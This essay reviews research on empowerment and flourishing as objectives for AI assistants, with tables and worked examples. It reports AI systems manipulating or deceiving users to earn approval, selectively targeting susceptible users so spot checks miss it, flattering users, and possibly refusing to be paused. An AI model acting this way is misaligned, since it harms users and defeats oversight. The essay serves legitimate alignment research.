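A machine that helps people usually has to work out what they want, and it can do harm if it guesses wrong. Empowerment appeals to designers because a machine could expand what a person can do and leave her to decide how to use that ability.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues tested this on a small grid in *AvE* (2020). A simulated person stood at the centre, surrounded by four blocks too heavy for her to move. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square she wanted to reach. Some versions of the assistant guessed her destination from her movements, while another tried to increase her empowerment.

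| What the assistant did | How often she arrived | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two destinations, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guessed between two destinations, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Guessed among all the squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased her empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The guessing assistants failed when they put a block on top of the square that the person they were helping wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave them no new evidence, and neither she nor the assistant moved again. The empowering assistant avoided this but took longer, so guessing is better when a designer can list a few likely goals and be confident that the right one is among them.

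Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so as a proxy the copilot simulated ten random futures from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. When the researchers added this measure to the copilot's reward, successful landings rose from 17 to 33 per cent.

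The players also rated their control over the lander higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but after a correction for the number of questions, this difference could be due to chance. Some said the copilot made the lander steadier but reduced sideways control somewhat.

When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight relative to landing, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A craft can move in many directions only while it is in the air, so a copilot built mainly to preserve options gains little by landing. An assistant with the same fault could keep a person's options open for centuries without helping her use any of them.

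### Counting what she actually tends to do

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behaviour. Its "effective empowerment" measures how much her present action, chosen as she usually chooses, affects where she will be some random number of steps later. The assistant adds this up over time, giving later moments less weight. It therefore tries to increase the effect of the kinds of things she usually does, and needn't create options she would never use.

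They also proved a link between this quantity and how well people achieve their goals. A person with effective empowerment E gets an average reward of at least (e/β)√E, where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. Quadrupling E therefore doubles this minimum.

The proof needs a long enough horizon and two strong assumptions. The first is that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world, so she is as likely to want any one state as any other. The second is that she can always reach every state. Nobody could die or lose anything for good in such a world, so the theorem offers little reassurance about the decisions that matter most in a very long life.

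In tests on Overcooked, a game about cooking together, the assistant helped a program that imitated human players. The pair scored 72, 8.4 and 91 in three kitchens, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 when the assistant moved at random. Du's method did worse than random movement in all three. In one kitchen, the new assistant followed its partner's lead. It waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full.

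No real people took part, and Myers and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection. Having a child leaves a couple with far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having one.

Effective empowerment can also be zero for people with settled habits. If Greene's contented gardener never varies her daily routine, her actions carry no information about her future beyond what anyone could already predict. An assistant that went by this measure alone would therefore have no reason to help her, however much she enjoys her days.

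### Finishing what a programmer was about to type

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write programs. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but later includes a decision the programmer would have made differently.

Their solution was to train an assistant to complete only what is predictable. A language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. If the programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives her little influence over how the program turns out, so she loses little by leaving them to the assistant. She takes over when there is a real choice to make.

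Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, spending 15 minutes with each on a programming problem. Fourteen said they would enjoy using this assistant more.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

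People accepted a larger share of the new assistant's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person instead of 21. They may mainly have liked being interrupted less. In a separate test, a language model took the programmer's place. Its average success rate with the new assistants was nearly three times its rate with assistants trained on the same programs without the threshold. All the tests used competition problems, which are tidier than most programming.

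Code can also be predictable and still important. An obvious error check may prevent a disaster, while a variable's name may be hard to guess and make no difference.

How much the assistant leaves to the person depends on how well its model predicts her. In the study with real people, the assistant could write until the combined probability of its text fell below one in sixteen. If the model gives each piece of text a 90 per cent chance, the assistant can write 26 pieces before reaching that limit. At 99 per cent it can write 275, and at 99.9 per cent about 2,770. After three hundred years with the same person, an assistant might predict nearly everything she was about to write, and this rule would then leave her almost nothing to do. She could still reject its suggestions, but it would no longer identify the points where she had a choice.

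### Power over the long term

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines a measure of power based on how well people could achieve each of a wide range of goals they might have. The measure allows for people's limited reasoning and for how others are likely to behave. It gives more weight to those with little power, and counts power in the future as well as now.

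It matters whether a measure counts outcomes or chances of success. Suppose one woman can achieve any of four goals for certain, and another has a 50 per cent chance of achieving whichever of eight she chooses. Adding up the chances gives each woman a score of four. A designer who thinks reliability matters could square each chance first, which gives the first woman four and the second two.

Heitzig and Potham expect, based on their analysis and a small grid experiment, that a machine with this objective would accept correction and ask for confirmation before making an irreversible change. But they also expect that it might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to let people pause it, or move power from one person to another. They say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because the machine would produce them only when doing so increased human power overall.

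That defence assumes that the total measures everything that matters about power. Suppose a machine exaggerates a woman's chances of becoming a surgeon, she trains because of this, and she ends up able to do far more. Her power has grown, but she made the choice without an accurate picture of it, and she could reasonably resent being misled.

The calculation also relies on the machine's model of her. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to "wishful thinking". If the model wrongly predicted that she could follow a 600-page manual, for example, the machine could hand her the manual and record a large increase in her power.

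*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the original measure for leaving out people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, and how to combine the interests of several people. It tries to fill some of these gaps, and borrows methods from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's interests into one decision.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of the formula in which a person sees what happens after each step and can adjust. In the original formula, she has to choose the whole sequence of steps in advance. The newer version measures her influence in bits, which can also express the number of goals she might have. Picking one of a million possible goals takes about 20 bits. If her only influence over a powerful machine were to answer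 one yes-or-no question a day, she would need at least 20 days to tell it which goal she wanted, however capable the machine was.

### A box left in the corridor

Most of these experiments involve one person and one machine, but *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander. Its grids contain two simulated people, the user and the bystander, and an assistant that tries to increase only the user's options. Both people want to reach a star and can stand on it together, so their goals don't conflict.

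In the first grid, the assistant freed the user from a corner by pushing a box into a narrow corridor, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective gave it no reason to do either. The researchers tried four measures of the user's influence or choice, and all had the same effect. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four turns, and it learned to do so more and more often because this helped the user.

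Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the star and a key that both people had to collect. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the corridor, where the assistant couldn't push the box.

They also tried an assistant that increased the sum of both people's empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 versions and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander did better at reaching the goal, but the user did worse than with an assistant that served only her. Someone therefore has to decide how much less to help one person for the sake of another's freedom, because measuring empowerment doesn't settle that.

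The researchers designed the first grid to show the problem, with a corridor that only one person could use at a time and the user stuck in a corner, so the figure of 106 out of 110 doesn't estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders in ordinary homes. But the mechanism is realistic, since a robot that clears one flat by piling boxes outside the next harms the neighbours in the same way. People who lived for centuries would pass through a great many shared corridors.

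Adding two people's scores is also a rough measure, because each person's influence depends on what the other does. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for a single agent doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

### Which options, and for how long

Empowerment counts the outcomes a person can choose among but ignores their value. A choice of thirteen ice creams gives a woman 3.70 bits, while a choice between visiting her dying mother and staying at home gives her one bit. The option of taking a drug that nobody can give up would add to the count, even though such an option can do harm. A designer could give better outcomes more weight, but would then need to know what was good for her, and empowerment was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

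The answer also depends on how far ahead the machine looks. Suppose a workshop lets her make any of 20 things, both this year and in ten years. Medical school leaves her two options this year but 200 in ten years. At a one-year horizon, the workshop gives 4.3 bits and medical school gives 1, so the machine would steer her away from becoming a doctor. At a ten-year horizon, the workshop still gives 4.3 bits, but medical school gives 7.6.

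A longer horizon can make the measure less useful. On an open ten-by-ten grid, opposite corners are 18 steps apart, so a person with 18 steps or more can reach all 100 squares from anywhere. Every starting square then scores 6.64 bits, and the measure no longer distinguishes between them. Similarly, a machine that looked a thousand years ahead might rate a wasted decade the same as a good one, as long as the person could still do everything afterwards. It would respond only to losses that were permanent or very slow to repair.

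Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect, so that its empowerment falls to zero. An assistant built to increase a person's empowerment would therefore have a strong reason to keep her alive, even if she had run out of categorical desires. Suppose she always has 13 options, and being able to end her life adds a fourteenth, which raises her empowerment from 3.70 bits to 3.81. If she kept that option and used it after 300 years, her yearly scores would add up to about 1,140, compared with about 5,290 if the assistant took it away and she lived for 1,430 years.

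An assistant built to increase this total would therefore score higher by making a reversible elixir irreversible. That would remove the main protection for someone who turns out like Elina Makropulos. A designer could forbid it, but the rule would have to come from outside the measure.

### Asking for a chair and making one

Du and colleagues hoped their assistant would clear a person's path rather than carry her, but clearing the path doesn't always give her more empowerment. If a machine carried her wherever she pointed, she would have as much empowerment as if she had walked, because her pointing would determine where she ended up.

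John Striver, the carpenter in Suits's utopia, shows how much empowerment a person can gain while losing achievement. If he can make any one of 16 pieces of furniture by hand in a month, he has 4 bits of empowerment over what he will own at the end. If he can ask a computer for any one of a million pieces, he has almost 20 bits. A machine that maximised his empowerment would answer his requests, and its objective would not require it to leave him anything difficult to do. He would have far more options but would no longer achieve anything by making the furniture himself.

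Part of the problem is what the designer chooses to count as an outcome. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin and colleagues, discusses someone turning a page with her left or right hand. The two actions have the same outcome if only the page matters, but different outcomes if she also perceives her hands. Similarly, a designer could count "a chair I made" and "a chair I asked for" as different outcomes. Striver would then have a reason to value an assistant that left the tools within reach. But making the chair would still be only one more outcome, worth no more than getting it in another colour.

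Empowerment can also be high when a person doesn't understand what she can do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on how the world really works, from subjective empowerment, which depends on what the agent believes. If a woman can enter all 13 rooms of a house but thinks only two are unlocked, she has 3.70 bits of objective empowerment and one bit of subjective empowerment. An assistant that raised only her objective empowerment could surround her with machines she had no idea how to use, while one that raised only her subjective empowerment could tell her that locked doors were open.

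In Brändle's study, players stopped favouring the things that would let them make more when the researchers replaced the names in the game with ones that gave no clue to what things were. People seem to need some idea of how the world works before they can pursue options. A machine that understood everything on a person's behalf might leave her with plenty of options and no way to judge them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for related problems in real conversations with AI assistants.

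Finally, a person can have a lot of empowerment without her choices having lasting consequences. Suppose a machine lets a woman do whatever she likes to her garden each day and restores it every night. She has as much empowerment as any other gardener over an afternoon, but none over a year, because the garden will look the same whatever she does. Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon would reveal that loss, but it still wouldn't distinguish a garden her neighbours love from one nobody sees.

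## Flourishing as a target for machines

A designer who wants people to live well, not just have options, could score a machine on how well a person's life goes as a whole.

### Satisfying people by changing them

The oldest worry about such an objective is that it may be easier to change a person than to improve her life. Suppose a machine has to raise the share of a woman's desires that come true. Six of her ten desires have come true. The machine could spend years helping her achieve the other four, or it could remove them from her brain, which would raise the share from 60 to 100 per cent at once.

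In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an enormously powerful "Golem Genie" that enforces, with complete literalness, whatever moral theory people give it. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill space with tiny minds that each repeat one blissful experience. If told to minimise suffering, it would find a painless way to kill everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it could probably do so more fully by rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground than by building a utopia.

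They give two reasons why rewiring people's desires would win. A single person's preferences often contradict one another, so no possible world could satisfy them all. Different people's desires also conflict, as when two billionaires each want the world's longest yacht. Editing the desires would solve both problems. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such results "perverse instantiation". Its examples include a machine that makes people smile by paralysing their faces into permanent grins.

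A hedonist needn't regard all of this as a failure. Muehlhauser and Helm infer from people's dislike of such worlds that people value things other than pleasure. Nozick inferred the same from people's refusal to enter the experience machine, and both inferences are open to the same doubts. The case of the ten desires is harder to dismiss, because the woman wanted the last four fulfilled and never asked anyone to remove them.

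Designers could forbid brain surgery, but the machine could still use a milder version of the trick through conversation alone. If it talked her out of one unfulfilled ambition, six of her nine remaining desires would have come true, and her score would rise to 67 per cent.

### Leaving one value out

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that even a long list of goods could lead to disaster if it left out a single one. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but never gets bored, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another has all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has no friends. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, though not that every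 omission would be. He also doesn't expect a machine to acquire a missing value by becoming more intelligent, since he thinks the human dislike of repetition, for example, is an accident of evolution.

The damage done by leaving something out of a machine's objective depends on how hard the machine optimizes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four things but include only two, advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, in its objective. The total value is the sum of the four scores, and because people's attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with high scores for the two omitted things, and no score can fall below zero.

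| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Machine's score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine does good, because the two things in its objective were badly neglected. The total falls below its starting level only after the machine's score passes 14 out of a possible 14.1, so in this example the omission leaves people worse off than before only if the machine pursues its objective almost to the limit.

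The result is much worse if the neglected goods can fall far below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually make things worse than any given level. The main condition is that no single good can grow or shrink without limit while the total stays above a given level. A person who can choose to end her life has something like a floor on how bad it can get, because she can stop when the years ahead look worse than nothing. A machine that took away that option would also remove the floor.

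A very long life also gives a machine more time to change the person living it. A machine that moves her a hundredth of the way to its maximum each year will seem harmless for decades but get her there within a century or so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, people can avoid the loss by regularly revising the objective. Someone who lives for centuries will have many chances to do that, as long as the machine hasn't changed what she would ask for.

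*On the fragility of values* argues that if somebody could write down human values in full, they would be fairly robust, even in a machine that also had another goal. Suppose a share x of the world's resources gives people 100√x points of value, and the rest produces 100(1 − x) points of paperclips. A machine that maximises the sum will spend a quarter of the resources on people, who get 50 of a possible 100 points. If it counts each paperclip point ten times, people get 5 points. A machine that also pursues something worthless can therefore leave people with a tolerable outcome if the weights are reasonable, but writing down the human part is still the hard step.

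### Adding flourishing to profit

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a mixed objective of this kind:

R = αΠ + βF.

Π is what companies already pursue, such as profit or engagement. F, the flourishing score, is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. The weights α and β set how much Π and F each count, and Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1 as machines make goods abundant.

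Much depends on how anyone measures F. Suppose a machine can choose between two policies that produce the same Π.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in true flourishing | +2 | −3 |
| Change in reported flourishing | +2 | +5 |
| Change in R if F is the truth | +2β | −3β |
| Change in R if F is what people report | +2β | +5β |

A machine that designers score on reports will choose policy B for every positive β. B's lead is 3β, so the harmful policy gets further ahead as flourishing is given more weight, including if β rises because goods become abundant. Policy B could be to provide a companion that people love and that slowly replaces their friends, or to persuade people to expect less from life.

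Better measurement would help. If a share w of the score came from a measure that tracked the truth, B would score 5(1 − w) − 3w, or 5 − 8w, and A would outscore B once w was above three-eighths. Ruan and colleagues want to combine surveys with records of what people do and how they fare. But they acknowledge that such records are ambiguous, since more days off sick could mean that a workforce is less healthy or that it has better access to care.

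They also say the formula isn't ready to serve as a machine's reward. They would approve an AI system only if total flourishing rose compared with what would have happened without it, no dimension fell below an agreed minimum, and no group suffered an unacceptable loss. The result would also have to hold under other reasonable weights, and no feasible alternative could be better. In their invented example, an employer's output rises by 15 per cent but its workers lose autonomy and meaning, so the project fails the test. These rules are sensible for a committee, and they would stop a machine from trading friendship for income, but they wouldn't stop it from raising the reports on every dimension at once.

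The list is also an imperfect fit for a very long life. Its six dimensions don't include challenge, discovery or novelty, so the man who spends a thousand years carving table legs could score well if he were healthy, solvent and on good terms with his neighbours. Planetary wellbeing is on the list and matters, but it isn't part of how well a person's own life goes. Ruan and colleagues intend others to extend the list, which is fair, but Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when people leave out something important.

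### What she would want if she knew more

Designers could tell a machine to work out the list instead of writing it themselves. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which a machine would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Muehlhauser and Helm also recommend theories based on idealised preferences. The approach works sensibly in the case of Portenoy's patient. She craved the current from her electrode but also begged her family to limit it, and with a clear head she would presumably have wanted the limit.

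It works less well for the mathematician who wants to find a proof herself. If she knew more, she would know the proof and no longer want to look for it. In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking instead what her better-informed self would want her actual self to want. That self could advise the machine not to reveal the proof.

The idea is harder to apply to questions about centuries. To advise her on whether to live another thousand years, her informed self would need to know what those years would be like. If it learned this by living through them, even in simulation, it might become as jaded as Elina Makropulos, or so changed that its advice was no longer hers. The order in which it learned things could matter too, because someone who discovered solitude before adventure might develop different tastes from someone who discovered adventure first. And she couldn't check whether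 the machine had described her informed self correctly without becoming that self.

### Serving someone who will change

Ordinary preferences change even without idealising. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders a burger. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier request or her current one, and it may also be able to influence what she wants in the future.

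The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. He rates the first one at −100 and later ones at +100.

| Whose preferences the system serves | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | It converts him | It keeps feeding him theories |
| Bob's at the start | It leaves him alone | It keeps feeding him theories |

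Under the first rule, conversion yields a net gain over three or more rounds, because −100 + 100 + 100 is already positive. Systems that learn to maximise clicks follow something like this rule. The second rule gives no reward for converting a sceptic but locks everyone into the views they started with. Training on stored human judgements carries a similar risk. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that such a model keeps optimising for those judgements while its users and the world change.

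Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for whose preferences should count. Each either encouraged influence that people might reasonably object to or was so cautious that the machine would often do nothing. One of their cases, adapted from Parfit, shows why a neat rule is hard to find. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it and object to the help his earlier self would have welcomed.

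The longer people live, the more a machine may gain by changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues show that, under fairly weak conditions, a system that maximises people's satisfaction as they feel it at the time has an incentive to influence them if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose changing a woman's tastes causes 100 points of distress but makes her easier to please, which adds one point of satisfaction a year. The change would lower her total by 40 points over 60 years but raise it by 1,330 over 1,430 years, so the machine would make it only when planning for the longer life. Shortening the machine's planning horizon would remove this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues found that short horizons can create others.

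They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. But friends have far less power over one another than such a machine would have over Bob, and they seldom plan a thousand years ahead.

### A good assistant instead of a good life

A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong target even when they don't change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) starts with how machines learn preferences. A common model assumes that people are more likely to choose better options, but don't always do so. In this model, the probability of choosing an option worth U is proportional to e^(rU), where r measures how reliably people choose well.

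Suppose a woman listens to *Figaro* on 73 per cent of evenings and sits in silence on the rest. The model fits if r is 1 and *Figaro* is worth one point more than silence. It fits equally well if r is −1 and *Figaro* is worth one point less, because the two minus signs cancel. On the second reading, she prefers silence but usually chooses *Figaro*. Nobody would believe this, but her behaviour alone can't rule it out, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that preferring simpler explanations can't either. The machine therefore needs a separate assumption about how people go wrong.

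Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people often build preferences on the spot from reasons and values that have no common scale. A woman might be unable to choose between a century with her family and a century exploring. If she valued the two exactly equally, a slightly better ship would make her choose exploring. If it doesn't, no single number can represent the value of each century to her, and F has to assign her a ranking she doesn't have.

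Their alternative is to design each AI system to meet the standards of its role, as people expect of a good nurse or teacher. Everyone with a stake in the role would help to agree on those standards. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant rather than to maximise anyone's satisfaction. The proposal's greatest strength is probably that it doesn't try to write down what makes a life good. A decent assistant wouldn't improve its own score by talking a client out of her ambitions. But somebody still has to decide what a good assistant does when Alice orders the burger, and standards agreed on in one century might suit nobody in the next.

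*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI assistants that actively support flourishing while staying safe. The team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They don't choose between theories of wellbeing, but treat pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and the development of human capacities as parts of a good life that affect one another. They want many communities to set their own versions of a good life.

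To avoid paternalism, they separate guidance a person has asked for from guidance others impose. A woman who wants an assistant that pushes her to practise the violin could choose one, and Alicorn, who resents being taught for her own good, could choose one that just answers. This handles differences between people better than any single F could, but one person's wishes can still differ over time. Alice authorised her assistant to refuse the burger, but if she had done so at 30, it isn't clear that the instruction should still bind her at 600. An expiry date on such permissions would be a simple improvement.

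Unlike extrapolated volition, the proposal from Laukkonen and colleagues doesn't assume that everyone's idea of flourishing would converge if they thought for long enough. But it is vague, because they offer a research programme rather than a quantity that a machine could maximise.

### Marking the answers

Tests of flourishing need a measurable quantity. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues published in 2025, tests a model with 1,229 questions in seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct answer, and other language models grade the responses to the rest. The overall score is a geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the seven scores, so a high score in one area can't fully offset a low score in another. A model with six scores of 90 and one of 20 would have an ordinary average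 of 80 but a geometric mean of about 73.

Of the 28 models in the first round, the best scored 72 out of 100. The models did worst on faith, character and meaning. People disagree most about what a good answer is in these areas, so a low score may partly measure disagreement with whoever wrote the marking scheme. The results also date from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced most of the leading models.

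HumanAgencyBench, by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues (2025), tests whether an AI assistant leaves people in charge. Language models write the users' requests, and a separate model scores each reply against one of six rubrics. Assistants score well for asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for users' agency overall. Scoring each behaviour separately showed that Anthropic's models, which had the best results on the whole, did worst at avoiding manipulation of values. More capable models weren't consistently better.

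Neither benchmark measures what happens in people's lives. A model can give a man excellent advice about friendship, and he may take it as a reason to stay home and talk to the model. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly criticize tests that consist of one question and one answer. They want studies that follow people over time to find out whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent.

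### Four weeks with a chatbot

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a study of that kind in 2025. Cathy Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

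It is hard to say what caused these results. People chose how long to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. And as Ruan and colleagues point out, everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one was better than having none. The two averages are still a useful warning about F, because a designer who measured only loneliness would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in time spent with other people.

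Ruan and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues gave people more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. People with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with their in-person conversations and were more likely to return to the chatbot. This is close to policy B, though three weeks is too short to show whether anyone lost a friend.

### What users approve of

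For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, for signs that users might be losing touch with reality, adopting values that weren't theirs, or acting against their own. About one conversation in 1,300 had serious potential to distort someone's beliefs, and about one in 6,000 had serious potential to distort their actions. Milder cases were much more common. Some people asked the assistant to write difficult personal messages and apparently sent them word for word.

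The researchers measured the potential for harm and usually couldn't tell whether harm followed. Their most important finding is that users rated potentially disempowering conversations higher than others. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on borrowed values or scripted words and regretted it, but users who had acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably. In the earlier example, this means the person B harms sometimes gives it the better report.

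Training on approval can teach a machine to do harm. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants rated flattering replies as better, although those replies left them less willing to repair a quarrel. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because it was too sycophantic. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

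In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. In one case, a model acting as a therapist encouraged a recovering addict to take a small dose of his drug. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. Someone who checked conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

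Real users are harder to read than simulated ones, and companies use many signals besides approval. But a machine can earn its score by influencing the person instead of solving her problem, and this requires neither superintelligence nor brain surgery. It is the failure that Muehlhauser and Helm described, on a much smaller scale.

### From one conversation to a lifetime

A small risk per conversation adds up over a long life. At one conversation a day, a risk of one in 1,300 comes to about three severe cases in ten years and 400 in 1,430 years. This assumes that everyone is equally at risk every day, which is certainly wrong. A few people in a bad period probably account for many of the cases, and most people might never have one. But in a life of many centuries, nearly everyone will go through a bad period, and a study of separate conversations can't show whether people recover from what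 happens during it.

Slow losses are even harder to detect. Suppose that a woman loses 0.1 per cent of her judgement each week by relying on an assistant. After a four-week trial she would have lost 0.4 per cent, which no questionnaire would detect. After ten years she would have lost 41 per cent, and after fifty years 93 per cent. Every conversation could still have received the highest rating, because the assistant's advice was always better than what she would have decided alone. If she had used the same assistant to learn, her judgement might have grown just as slowly, and researchers couldn't have distinguished the two cases from the trial results.

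Laukkonen and colleagues suggest watching for early signs of long-term benefit, such as whether a person can later do alone what the assistant first helped her to do. This is a much better proxy than approval, and researchers could measure it within months. It suits skills she wants to have, but not tasks she would rather leave to a machine, such as her tax return. Nobody yet knows how well such signs predict anything over decades. The industry moves so quickly that people would have stopped using the assistant before a trial long enough to find out had finished.
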